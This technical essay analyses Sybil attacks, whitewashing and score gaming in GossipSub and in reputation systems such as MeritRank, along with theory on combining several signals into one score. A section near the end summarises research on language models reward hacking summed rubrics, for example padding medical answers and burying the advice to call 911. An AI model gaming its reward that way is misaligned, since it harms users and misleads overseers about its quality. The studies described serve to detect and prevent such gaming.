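- If a peer accepts any identity that q accepted identities vouch for, then q colluding attackers can vouch for as many false ones as they like.
- If honest peers don't coordinate the timing of their tests, even the weakest machine can get one identity accepted for every q honest peers. With 1,000 honest peers and q = 50, that is 20 identities.

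A test could therefore work only if all machines were about equally powerful and all peers tested all identities at the same moment. Douceur considers this unrealistic for a large network.

GossipSub's delivery threshold is a test of this kind, since every established mesh neighbour has to use bandwidth to meet it. But it is a weak test, because with the settings and traffic of the designers' April 2020 tests, an attacker could keep about 4,000 identities at the threshold with the bandwidth that one honest neighbour needs to forward everything.

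### Starting again at zero

Under Ethereum's 2022 GossipSub settings, one invalid message on the block topic lowers a peer's score by 0.8 × 140.45, or about 112 points. Neighbours prune a peer with that penalty, and libp2p's code still applies the penalty if the same identity soon reconnects. But if the operator generates a new key, the new identity starts with a score of zero.

An operator who can whitewash loses only the advantage that the old identity had over a newcomer, however large the penalty is. In GossipSub, this advantage is mainly a place in the mesh and the score bonuses for time in the mesh and first deliveries.

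The grace period for newcomers makes whitewashing more useful. If the delivery penalty starts after a minute, an operator can join the mesh, forward nothing for almost a minute, and then switch to another identity. Doing this all day would take about 1,440 keys, one for each identity. The main obstacle is getting each new identity into the mesh, which may have no room.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, studied how whitewashing harms honest newcomers. In their model, many players repeatedly meet in random pairs. Players have finite lives, can change identity, and occasionally make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation.

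To see why newcomers must be distrusted, suppose that good standing is worth 1 point per round and that cheating a partner brings a one-time gain of 3 points. If newcomers get full service immediately, a player can cheat, change identity and lose nothing. If newcomers get no service for four rounds, a player who does this loses 4 points to gain 3. But honest newcomers also lose 4 points, and any exemption for them would also cover cheaters with new identities.

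If players never made mistakes, they could trust all newcomers and threaten to stop after the first betrayal. Otherwise, an accidental betrayal would eventually trigger that threat and end the trust for everyone.

*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on this work, covers two remedies. One is to charge for each identity, which lets peers trust newcomers but keeps out people who have little to gain from joining. The other is to have each person commit to a single identity. Free identities that nobody can replace would remove the need for dues, but someone has to make sure each person gets only one.

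GossipSub puts newcomers at little disadvantage, though they rank below established neighbours when the mesh is too full. Starting them with a negative score would not help, because their neighbours would prune them before they could raise it.

### Charging for extra identities

The shared-address penalty is GossipSub's only built-in charge for running several identities at once. It grows with the square of the number of identities over the limit, and every identity on the address pays it. With Ethereum's weight of −35.11, three identities over the limit cost each one

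```
35.11 × 3² ≈ 316 points
```

Ethereum's topic cap is 32.72, so even excellent service in every topic would leave these identities at about −283. But if the limit is ten and the operator splits the 13 identities between two addresses, seven on one and six on the other, the penalty is zero. Meanwhile, 13 unrelated honest users sharing one address would each lose 316 points.

This penalty relies on a central authority, because the organisations that hand out internet addresses make them scarce. Douceur warned that a change to the address system could unintentionally weaken such defences, and gave a proposed IPv6 feature as an example. Eighteen years later, Least Authority's auditors recorded the same weakness in GossipSub's penalty.

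A moderate charge may be enough to deter selfish users. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2009), in *Manipulating Scrip Systems*, analysed networks whose members pay each other for services in a private currency. Extra identities make a member more likely to be picked for paid work. Let r be the chance of earning a unit of currency divided by the chance of wanting to spend one, and suppose the member stops working once it has k units. The share of its requests that it can afford is then

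```
(r − r^(k+1)) / (1 − r^(k+1))      or k/(k + 1) if r = 1
```

A member with r = 0.5, k = 5 and no extra identities can afford 49% of its requests. If each extra identity adds another 0.5 to r, one raises this to 83%, a second to 95% and a third to 98%. Even a small fee would make the third not worth adding. However, Kash and colleagues also found that the practice reinforces itself, because members without extra identities get less work as others add them. They therefore advise designers to discourage it early.

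An attacker who wants to surround a peer gets different returns. Suppose a peer picks six mesh neighbours at random from 50 honest candidates and some number of Sybil identities.

| Sybil identities | Share of candidates | Chance that all six neighbours are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 1% |
| 200 | 80% | 26% |
| 450 | 90% | 53% |

An attacker achieves almost nothing with the first 50 identities and much more with the next 150. A fee that stops a selfish user from adding a third identity may not deter an attacker who already plans to pay for hundreds.

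### Copying the whole network

The problem is more general in systems where peers report on each other. A reputation function takes a network of reports, such as "B did ten units of work for A", and gives every identity a score. The function is sybilproof if no operator can gain by adding identities and inventing reports among them. Two versions of this condition are common: either none of the operator's identities may score higher than the operator did alone, or none may catch up with or overtake anyone who ranked above the operator.

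Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, setting aside trivial functions such as one that gives everyone the same score. A function is symmetric if, as Traupman puts it, reputations don't change when someone relabels the nodes. Scores then depend only on the pattern of reports.

The proof works by copying the network:

1. Suppose Alice has the highest score in a network of 100 identities and Mallory has a low one.
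2. Mallory creates 100 new identities and has them file the same reports about each other as the 100 real ones did.
3. The network now consists of two identical halves. Swapping them changes only the names, so a symmetric function must give Alice and her copy the same score.
4. Mallory controls the copy, and so now has an identity that ranks level with the best in the network.

If the function divides a fixed total among all identities, copying may halve everyone's score, but Mallory still catches up in rank. The attack requires no real work, and no symmetric formula can prevent it.

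### Scores from a trusted starting point

The copying trick fails if each peer calculates scores from its own position in the network. Alice trusts her own records and scores others using chains of reports that start with her. No chain leads from Alice to Mallory's copy, so every identity in it scores zero. To connect the copy, Mallory needs a genuine report from someone Alice can reach through a chain, and getting that report takes real work.

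One such function uses maximum flow. It treats each report as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of work reported, and an identity's score is the most that can flow to it from Alice. Suppose Mallory did ten units of work for Alice and reports that a Sybil identity did 1,000 units for Mallory. All flow to the Sybil passes through Mallory, so the Sybil's score can't exceed ten.

Maximum flow therefore satisfies both versions of sybilproofness, but an attacker can still exploit it, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. Mallory can report ten units of work from each of 100 Sybils. Each Sybil gets a score of ten, and together they have 1,000. If a score of ten entitles an identity to some service, Mallory can claim that service 100 times.

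Stannat and colleagues therefore compare an attack's profit with its cost. The profit is the total reputation of all the attacker's identities, and the cost is the reputation the attacker earned through real work. An attack is strongly beneficial if its cost is zero or the ratio of profit to cost grows without limit as the attacker adds identities. This definition led them to correct a 2011 impossibility proof by Seuken and Parkes, which had treated the attacker's initial work as free. Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction. Stannat and colleagues then proved a similar impossibility result for functions that, like maximum flow, don't lower the scores of existing Sybils when new ones appear beside them.

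They also give conditions that limit the ratio. The main ones are that Sybils placed side by side score no more in total than one would alone, that the total score along a chain of Sybils stays finite, and that a peer gets a positive score only if a chain of reported work leads to it from the peer doing the scoring. GossipSub's score does not meet the last condition, because a silent newcomer earns points for time in the mesh.

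The first condition can also lower the scores of honest peers. In the example, it reduces the 100 Sybils to a combined score of ten, or 0.1 each if they share it equally. But if 100 honest peers had each really done ten units of work for Mallory, the reports would be the same, so these peers would also get 0.1 each.

The researchers want to know how much service an attacker can extract, but nobody can calculate that in advance, so they measure reputation as a proxy. They note that the two don't always match. In personalised PageRank, a relative of Google's method for ranking web pages, a peer's score is a share that can't exceed 1, so the gain in reputation is limited. An attacker can still report large amounts of work back and forth between two identities and get far more work out of the network than it contributes.

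### MeritRank's limits and their price

In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) try to keep attackers' gain from Sybil identities below a constant multiple of what the attackers earned honestly, rather than eliminate it. They conjecture that no reputation system can resist Sybils completely, work without trusted parties and cover every kind of contribution at the same time.

MeritRank can use random walks to score identities. A walk starts at the peer doing the scoring and moves from identity to identity, more often to those with more reported work. At each step it stops with probability α, which the paper calls transitivity decay. An identity's score depends on how often walks reach it.

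A short calculation shows how this limits an attack in which walks can reach the Sybils only through the attacker. After a walk reaches the attacker, it continues on average for at most

```
(1 − α) + (1 − α)² + (1 − α)³ + …  =  (1 − α) / α   further steps
```

Each step of a walk reaches at most one more Sybil, so the Sybils' total score can't exceed (1 − α)/α times the attacker's own, however many there are and however the attacker arranges them. But a high α also stops walks before they reach distant honest peers.

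| α | Most the Sybils can add, as a multiple of the attacker's score | Chance that a walk survives four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 41% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 13% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 3% |

A second rule, connectivity decay, lowers an identity's score if most walks reach it through a single other identity. Sybils usually fit that description, but so does an honest newcomer who has worked for only one person.

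Nasrulin and colleagues tested these rules on three years of activity by 2,057 users in the online forum of MakerDAO, an organisation that its members govern collectively. The simulated attacker started among the ten most reputable users and repeated its attack every week. Both rules limited the attacker's gain, but connectivity decay distorted other users' scores less.

A third rule gradually reduced the weight of old reports. This made the attacks more profitable because fresh reports counted for more, and the attacker could create new identities with fresh reports every week. GossipSub also gradually reduces the weight of old conduct, but each identity has to deliver messages to build up its counters.

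In *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks*, Nasrulin, Chotkan and Pouwelse (2023) applied MeritRank to a simulated Bitcoin network of 7,518 nodes. Sybils that only exchanged false reports with one attacker gained nothing. When the Sybils also connected to honest peers, the attacker and its Sybils ranked on average 12% higher than they deserved, but the attacker had to keep a large group of identities running to achieve this.

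In a test with selfish peers, each node gave 100 of its 125 places to reputable peers and left the other 25 for strangers. This cut the average delay caused by the selfish peers from 400 milliseconds to 20. The places for strangers let honest newcomers build a reputation, but an attacker with enough fresh identities could presumably take many of them.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do, whatever the size of the network. This guarantee is strong only if identities are scarce, because an attacker who can easily create more identities can multiply the permitted damage.

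### Private scores and shared reports

GossipSub peers don't share scores, so Sybils can't raise each other's scores with false praise or lower an honest peer's score with false accusations. Copying the network doesn't help an attacker either, because each identity has to serve a peer directly to earn a first-delivery bonus from that peer.

The drawback is that peers don't learn from each other's experience, so each one has to be cheated before it can recognise a cheater. In the earlier worked example, neighbour B withheld 20 messages before A pruned it. If B does the same to 1,000 peers in turn, it withholds 20,000 messages.

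Some systems combine the two kinds of evidence. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2022), in *Survey on social reputation mechanisms*, describe one called ARRep, which relies more on a peer's own experience as that experience grows:

```
score = a × own experience + (1 − a) × reports from others

a = number of own experiences / M, up to a maximum of 1
```

With M = 10, suppose a peer has dealt with a neighbour four times and rates it 0.25, while others report 0.9. The neighbour's score is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64. Honest reports correct for a run of bad luck, but reports from Sybils hide bad service until the peer has more experience of its own. ARRep gives less weight to reporters it rates as less credible, which should reduce the Sybils' influence.

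Counting a report only when a chain of real work supports it makes reports harder to fake, but it leaves many honest peers without a score. In a year of data from the file-sharing program Tribler, Nasrulin, Chotkan and Pouwelse found 27,259 peers, and the median peer had dealt with only one other. MeritRank could rank 600 to 1,000 peers from a typical peer's position.

Private scores suit GossipSub better than they would suit Tribler. Mesh neighbours on a busy topic exchange many messages a minute, so a peer quickly gathers its own evidence, whereas two file-sharers may never meet again. But a peer can't tell from its private scores whether a neighbour treats other peers differently, and sharing scores would help only if peers could be sure the scores came from different operators.

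## Theory: combining several signals into one score

A peer must combine several observations of a neighbour into one number, even if every identity belongs to a different operator. GossipSub sums over topics, whereas a minimum rule sets the score equal to the worst signal. In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) worked out when the minimum rule makes gaming unprofitable and simulated how much it harms honest participants.

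Prost developed the theory for MagMell, a proposed but unbuilt network where researchers would publish papers and assess each other's work. The theory applies to any score that combines several signals. Prost took the idea from HIV treatment, which combines several drugs. A virus that becomes resistant to only one drug gains little, because the others still suppress it.

### The gaming matrix

Suppose an attacker has several ways to inflate a score. Prost records their effects in a matrix C, where C(i,j) is the change in signal j from one unit of action i. If the attacker performs g(i) units of each action, then

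```
signal j = honest value of signal j + Σ g(i) × C(i,j)
```

Each action also has a cost c(i) per unit, measured in points of the score. The model assumes that all signals are on a common scale and that effects and costs grow in proportion to the amount of gaming. The attacker knows the rule, the matrix and the costs, and chooses the mix of actions that gains the most points after subtracting costs. The model treats a group of colluding accounts as a single attacker.

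The theory depends on whether the signals have an admissible weighting. A weighting is a set of weights w(j) that are zero or positive and sum to 1. It is admissible if no action would raise the weighted average by more than the action costs:

```
Σ w(j) × C(i,j)  ≤  c(i)   for every action i
```

Prost's first theorem describes what an attacker can gain under the minimum rule:

- If no weighting is admissible, some mix of actions raises every signal by more than the mix costs. The attacker's net gain then grows without limit.
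- If at least one weighting is admissible, the attacker's best net score is the lowest value that any admissible weighting gives to the honest signals. The gain can't exceed the gap between the account's strongest and weakest honest signals.

A weighted sum behaves differently. If its weights are admissible, gaming gains nothing, and otherwise the gain is unlimited.

### Two signals and one free action

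Take two signals, A and B, and one free action that raises A by 1 and lowers B by 0.5. An account starts with an honest profile of 4 on A and 6 on B.

| Units of gaming | A | B | Equal weights | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 1.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 24 | −4 | 10 | −4 |

With equal weights, each unit of gaming adds 0.25 to the score, so the attacker never has a reason to stop. Under the minimum rule, the score rises only until the two signals meet at 5.33, and further gaming lowers it. An account with an honest profile of (6, 4) gains nothing, because gaming lowers the signal that already determines its score.

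A weighting is admissible if A's weight is at most 1/3. With a weight of 1/3 on A and 2/3 on the other signal, the weighted sum stays at 5.33 no matter how much the attacker games it. This makes it safer than using the minimum of the signals, which lets the attacker gain 1.33 points.

But the designer must know the matrix to choose those weights. If the action lowers B by 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same weights reward gaming without limit. Under the minimum rule, the highest score the account can reach rises only from 5.33 to 5.54. The main argument for the minimum is that it works without the designer knowing which weights are safe, as long as some safe weights exist.

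Admissible weights may not exist even if every action lowers one of the signals. Suppose one free action raises A by 1 and lowers B by 0.5, and a second raises B by 1 and lowers A by 0.5. One unit of each raises both signals by 0.5, and the attacker can repeat this forever. The designer could prevent this by making each action cost at least 0.25, or by choosing signals that the actions lower more. For example, equal weights would be admissible if each action lowered the other signal by 1.

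### Why the limit holds

The attacker's problem is a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to limits that are also weighted sums. The attacker chooses a score t and the amounts g(i) to

```
maximise     t − Σ g(i) × c(i)
subject to   t ≤ signal j   for every signal j
             g(i) ≥ 0
```

Half of the proof takes only a few lines. The lowest signal can't exceed a weighted average of all the signals, so for any admissible weighting

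```
lowest signal  ≤  Σ w(j) × signal j
               =  Σ w(j) × honest signal j  +  Σ g(i) × [ Σ w(j) × C(i,j) ]
               ≤  Σ w(j) × honest signal j  +  Σ g(i) × c(i)
```

Subtracting the attacker's costs from both sides of the inequality gives an upper bound on the net score. Each admissible weighting gives one such bound, and the lowest is the tightest. The bound can't exceed the strongest honest signal, because a weighted average of the honest signals can't.

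The other half shows that the attacker can reach the lowest ceiling. Finding that ceiling is a linear program, the "dual" of the attacker's. By a standard theorem, the two programs have the same optimal value whenever an admissible weighting exists. If none exists, the attacker's program has no upper limit. Prost uses a related result, Ville's theorem, to show that in that case some mix of actions raises every signal by more than it costs.

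In the example, the lowest ceiling for (4, 6) is 4 × 1/3 + 6 × 2/3 = 5.33. For (6, 4), it is 4, the honest score, with all the weight on B.

### Small amounts of gaming

Real signals level off as gaming increases, so their response doesn't stay proportional. Prost's second theorem assumes nearly proportional effects only for small amounts of gaming. The other assumptions are unchanged, and the theorem concerns only the account's weakest signal, or signals if several are tied.

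If some admissible weighting puts all its weight on those weakest signals, any gain from a small amount of gaming shrinks faster than the amount itself. Otherwise, some small amount of gaming brings a net gain. For an account with a single weakest signal, removing the incentive to game therefore requires that every action cost at least as much as it adds to that signal. The account at (4, 6) would need a cost of 1 per unit to have no reason to game.

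When the score is the minimum of the two signals, an account at (5, 5) gains nothing by gaming, even though nothing else discourages it. The first small step raises A but lowers B, so the score falls. With an equally weighted sum, that step and the next would both raise the score, so attackers who learn by trial and error could build up to a larger exploit one small success at a time. Under the minimum, a balanced account's score rises only when all its signals rise together.

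The same applies to honest improvement. If genuine work improves only one of two equally weak signals, the minimum doesn't reward it either.

### Sums and stricter rules in AI training

Language models are trained by trial and error, and several experiments in 2026 found that this training exploited summed scores in this way. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a small model was trained to answer medical questions. A judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the criteria met. After training, the score on criteria of this kind had risen from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on separate criteria written by doctors and not used in training had fallen from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers had become four times as long and often buried the important advice. In one emergency, the instruction to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

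The incentive was visible before training. Adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, with no analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points.

The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, and counted a group only if the answer met all of its criteria. This recovered a third of the loss. Their full method, which also cancels a group's reward for faults such as delaying urgent care, scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria. That is better than adding up the criteria but well below the untrained model's 54.1. But having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of the loss without any grouping. The experiment is good evidence against adding up separate criteria, but weaker evidence that an all-or-nothing rule is the best replacement.

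Changing the weights may not be enough. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes models rewarded separately for correct answers and for brief ones. Short correct answers were possible, but the models learned to give a bare guess and solved only 14% to 22% of the problems within four attempts. Lowering the weight on brevity delayed this collapse but did not reliably prevent it. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the total reward in mathematics training rose while accuracy fell, because gains on format and length outweighed the loss.

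### The minimum rule in GossipSub

Under Ethereum's 2022 settings, the peer in Kumar and colleagues' counterexample withholds messages from two topics but still scores higher than the slow, honest newcomer from the earlier comparison. Using the lowest topic score instead of the sum over topics ranks the newcomer higher.

| Rule | Peer that starves two topics | Slow honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
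| Sum of all topics | 8.29 | 2.27 |
| Lowest topic | −25.00 | 0.23 |
| Lowest topic, plus 30 points from the application for the first peer | 5.00 | 0.23 |

Under the minimum rule, neighbours would prune the dishonest peer at the next heartbeat and keep the newcomer, because the minimum is positive only if every topic score is positive. Prost's limit on an attacker's gain doesn't explain this result, since it concerns attackers who want the highest score, and a GossipSub attacker may need only a positive one.

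The last row shows how a positive application score could undo this, because GossipSub adds that score after combining the topics. A large enough bonus can bring the dishonest peer back above zero. The 30 points are invented, but some networks do give such bonuses. *GossipSub App Specific Score*, the documentation for the Flow blockchain's scoring code, describes a mix of penalties and rewards that depends partly on whether a peer has staked money. The copy on pkg.go.dev also mentions a maximum reward. To prevent compensation, a designer could include the application's score in the minimum, or allow only penalties to be added afterwards.

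With no positive global term, taking the minimum satisfies Kumar and colleagues' Property 1, because the overall score stays at zero or below if any topic score does. The minimum also makes the topic cap, which they advise against, less necessary. For their peer that does well in every topic, the lowest topic is worth only 7.78 points, so the 35.11-point shared-address penalty would make the peer's score negative even without a cap.

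However, the minimum fails Property 2. If that peer delivers three messages too few in its aggregate topic, which scores 13.83, the topic's score drops by about 0.3, but the overall score remains 7.78 because a subnet still has the lowest score. Like a cap, the minimum hides some misbehaviour, but only while the affected topic scores at least as high as another one.

The neighbour can also still offset a shortfall within a topic. Suppose it has spent 150 units of time in the aggregate mesh, is never the first to deliver, and keeps its delivery counter at 2 when the threshold is 10. If the shortfall counts once, as in the Go code, its score for that topic is

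```
0.5 × (0.0324 × 150 − 0.064 × 8²) = 0.38
```

That score is higher than the newcomer's 0.23. If the withholding peer's scores in its other topics are even higher, the minimum rule ranks it above the newcomer even though it withholds 80% of what the threshold requires. To prevent this, the scoring peer would also have to apply the rule to the terms within each topic.

Ethereum's topic scores also don't meet Prost's assumption of a common scale. With three subnets, excellent service in one earns about 7.8 points. With 64 subnets, each subnet topic has a smaller weight, and the same service earns less than 0.4. Among good neighbours, the minimum topic score would then almost always come from a subnet, and service on blocks would hardly affect the ranking. Raising a topic's weight gives it more influence on a sum, but makes a topic with a positive score less likely to determine the minimum.

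### Honest peers with one weak signal

Using the minimum can penalise a good peer for a single lapse. Suppose the peer that does well everywhere, whose topics add up to 59.42 points, delivers one message too few in one subnet. The penalty is 37.55/3, or about 12.5 points. The peer would keep almost 47 points before the cap under the sum, but under the minimum its score would be 7.8 − 12.5 = −4.7, and its neighbour would prune it from all five meshes, including the four in which it served perfectly.

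The risk grows with the number of signals, because even a good peer is likely to have bad luck on one of many. Prost ran into this problem with the first version of MagMell, which converted ten signals into percentiles and took the lowest. It set missing signals to the 25th percentile, so a newcomer who had done nothing ranked at the 89th percentile overall, above a strong, established researcher at the 75th. If ten signals were independent, only 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of accounts would have all of them above the 25th percentile.

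Prost's remedy is to distinguish merit from integrity. Recognition by other researchers measures merit, so differences between honest accounts are informative. For integrity signals, such as whether reviewers take long enough to have read a paper, honest accounts are all normal and the differences between them are mostly noise. MagMell therefore ranks accounts on merit and only screens them on integrity:

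```
screen = min( 1, percentile / tolerance )
```

With a tolerance of 2%, any account above the 2nd percentile passes the screen with a value of 1. Suppose an author is at the 42nd percentile for merit and the 10th for reading time. A plain minimum gives 0.10, while the screened version gives 0.42. If the reading time were at the 0.5th percentile, the screen value would be 0.25 and would lower the author's score.

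GossipSub's delivery penalty has a similar shape to a screen, but GossipSub adds the penalty to the bonuses, whereas a screen limits how high bonuses can raise the score.

Screening doesn't remove the problem of many signals. If each of Ethereum's 64 subnets had one such screen and the signals were independent, about 73% of honest neighbours would fall below the tolerance on at least one.

A percentile also depends on what everyone else does. In one of Prost's simulations, a coalition of 5% of authors always cited and endorsed each other. Without screens, its members ranked 45 points above honest authors of the same quality. Percentile screens reduced that lead only to 34 points, because a 2% tolerance can't flag most of a group that makes up 5% of the population. Adding a fixed limit on mutual citations put the coalition 27 points below comparable honest authors. In GossipSub, however, a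 fixed threshold that suits heavy traffic can cut off honest peers in a quiet network.

### The price for honest accounts

Prost measured the remaining drawback on populations of 3,000 simulated honest accounts, each with a hidden quality that determined how much recognition its papers received. The table shows how closely each rule's ranking matched that quality, where 1 is a perfect match. The geometric mean multiplies the signals instead of adding them, then takes a root.

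| Strength of the link between quality and recognition | Minimum | Mean | Geometric mean | Merit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Baseline | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Strong | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The minimum ranked honest accounts worse than the other three rules in each case. It trailed the mean most when recognition was a weak indicator of quality, which is when information from the other signals would be most useful.

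Screens also produced false alarms. In the baseline, 15% of honest accounts fell below the tolerance on at least one screen, but most of them had an even lower merit score, so the screen did not affect their rank. About 7% of all honest accounts lost rank, and 5% lost at least ten points, enough for MagMell to refer them to a human examiner. If examiners cleared 90% of the honest accounts referred to them, about 0.5% of all honest accounts would face a wrongful sanction.

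These errors fall more often on accounts with unusual habits. In a more varied population, Prost gave 30% of accounts an unusual but legitimate habit, such as reading fast or publishing in bursts. MagMell sent 9.5% of these accounts to an examiner, compared with 3.5% of the others. The equivalent in a peer network might be an honest operator with an unusual connection.

In the baseline, 23% of honest accounts would also have ranked higher with a new identity than with their own. A new identity starts at about the 27th percentile by design. A lower starting rank would give fewer people a reason to switch but put honest newcomers at a greater disadvantage, the same trade-off Friedman and Resnick found.

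GossipSub would face a version of this problem. With the sum, the peer that starves two topics scores 8.29, so it has no reason to change identity. The minimum rule would give it −25, and it could reset its score to zero by switching to a new key. A stricter formula therefore makes whitewashing more attractive unless it is hard to get a new identity into the mesh.

### The rules under attack

Prost then simulated three attacks: publishing computer-generated papers, receiving citations from Sybil identities, and joining a ring whose members cite each other. The table shows the change in rank, in percentage points, for a newcomer with one strong paper. It doesn't deduct the cost of the attack.

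| Attack | Minimum | Mean | Geometric mean | Merit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 generated papers | +3.1 | −10.4 | −21.9 | +3.0 |
| 50 generated papers | −61.4 | −2.3 | −33.1 | +18.2 |
| 20 Sybil citations | −60.0 | +14.6 | −25.9 | +15.9 |
| 400 Sybil citations | −61.8 | +42.0 | −16.0 | +39.0 |
| 400 ring citations | −61.8 | −10.7 | −42.9 | +39.4 |

The large attacks fail badly when the score is the minimum of the signals, because they trigger a screen. For instance, one screen checks what share of an author's papers have been cited, and most generated papers receive no citations. When the score is the mean, Sybil citations work very well because the gain in recognition outweighs the loss on the signal for how trustworthy the endorsers are.

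The minimum does worse than the mean against the smallest attack. Five generated papers raise the newcomer's recognition slightly, and the screen allows a few uncited papers because honest authors have them too. This fits the second theorem. Merit was the weakest signal for 93% of honest accounts, so an attack has to cost at least what it adds to merit. For the newcomer, Prost put that at 0.53 percentile points per generated paper, 0.91 per Sybil citation and 1.56 per ring citation. These values were higher than an established researcher's because a newcomer has less evidence to outweigh. Nobody knows whether fees and other obstacles would cost attackers that much.

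The geometric mean is a strong alternative to the minimum. It is still a compensatory rule, and the newcomer's penalty for Sybil citations shrank from 26 to 16 points as the number of those citations grew from 20 to 400. But every attack that Prost tested lowered the attacker's rank under the geometric mean, which also ranked honest accounts better than the minimum did. Prost therefore doesn't claim that the simulations favour the minimum over the geometric mean.

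### An unknown matrix

All of these results come from synthetic data, and the attackers followed fixed plans. The testbed experiments on GossipSub had the same weakness. Prost has specified a simulation in which attackers evolve their own mix of actions against each rule, but has not run it.

The first theorem also assumes that effects stay proportional, and the second applies only to small amounts of gaming. Prost checked both on thousands of random cases and found no counterexample. This supports the mathematics but doesn't show that real signals behave like the model.

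To apply either theorem, designers need the matrix, which they can only estimate. A range for each entry is enough. Suppose gaming raises signal A by between 0.8 and 1.2 and lowers B by between 0.3 and 0.5. In the worst case, A rises by 1.2 and B falls by only 0.3. Any weighting that gives A at most 20% is admissible in that case, and therefore for all other values in those ranges, so a designer can check whether admissible weights exist with a single linear program. This test covers only known actions, though. Each new way of gaming the score adds a row to the matrix and may leave no admissible weighting.

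No way of combining signals helps against an action that raises all of them with little effort. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes a similar limit in AI training, where combining several different graders doesn't eliminate reward hacking because they all share some failures. In GossipSub, sending self-written messages is such an action if a neighbour does it in every topic. If publishing takes less effort than the points are worth to the neighbour, no weighting is admissible, and the minimum rises along with the sum.
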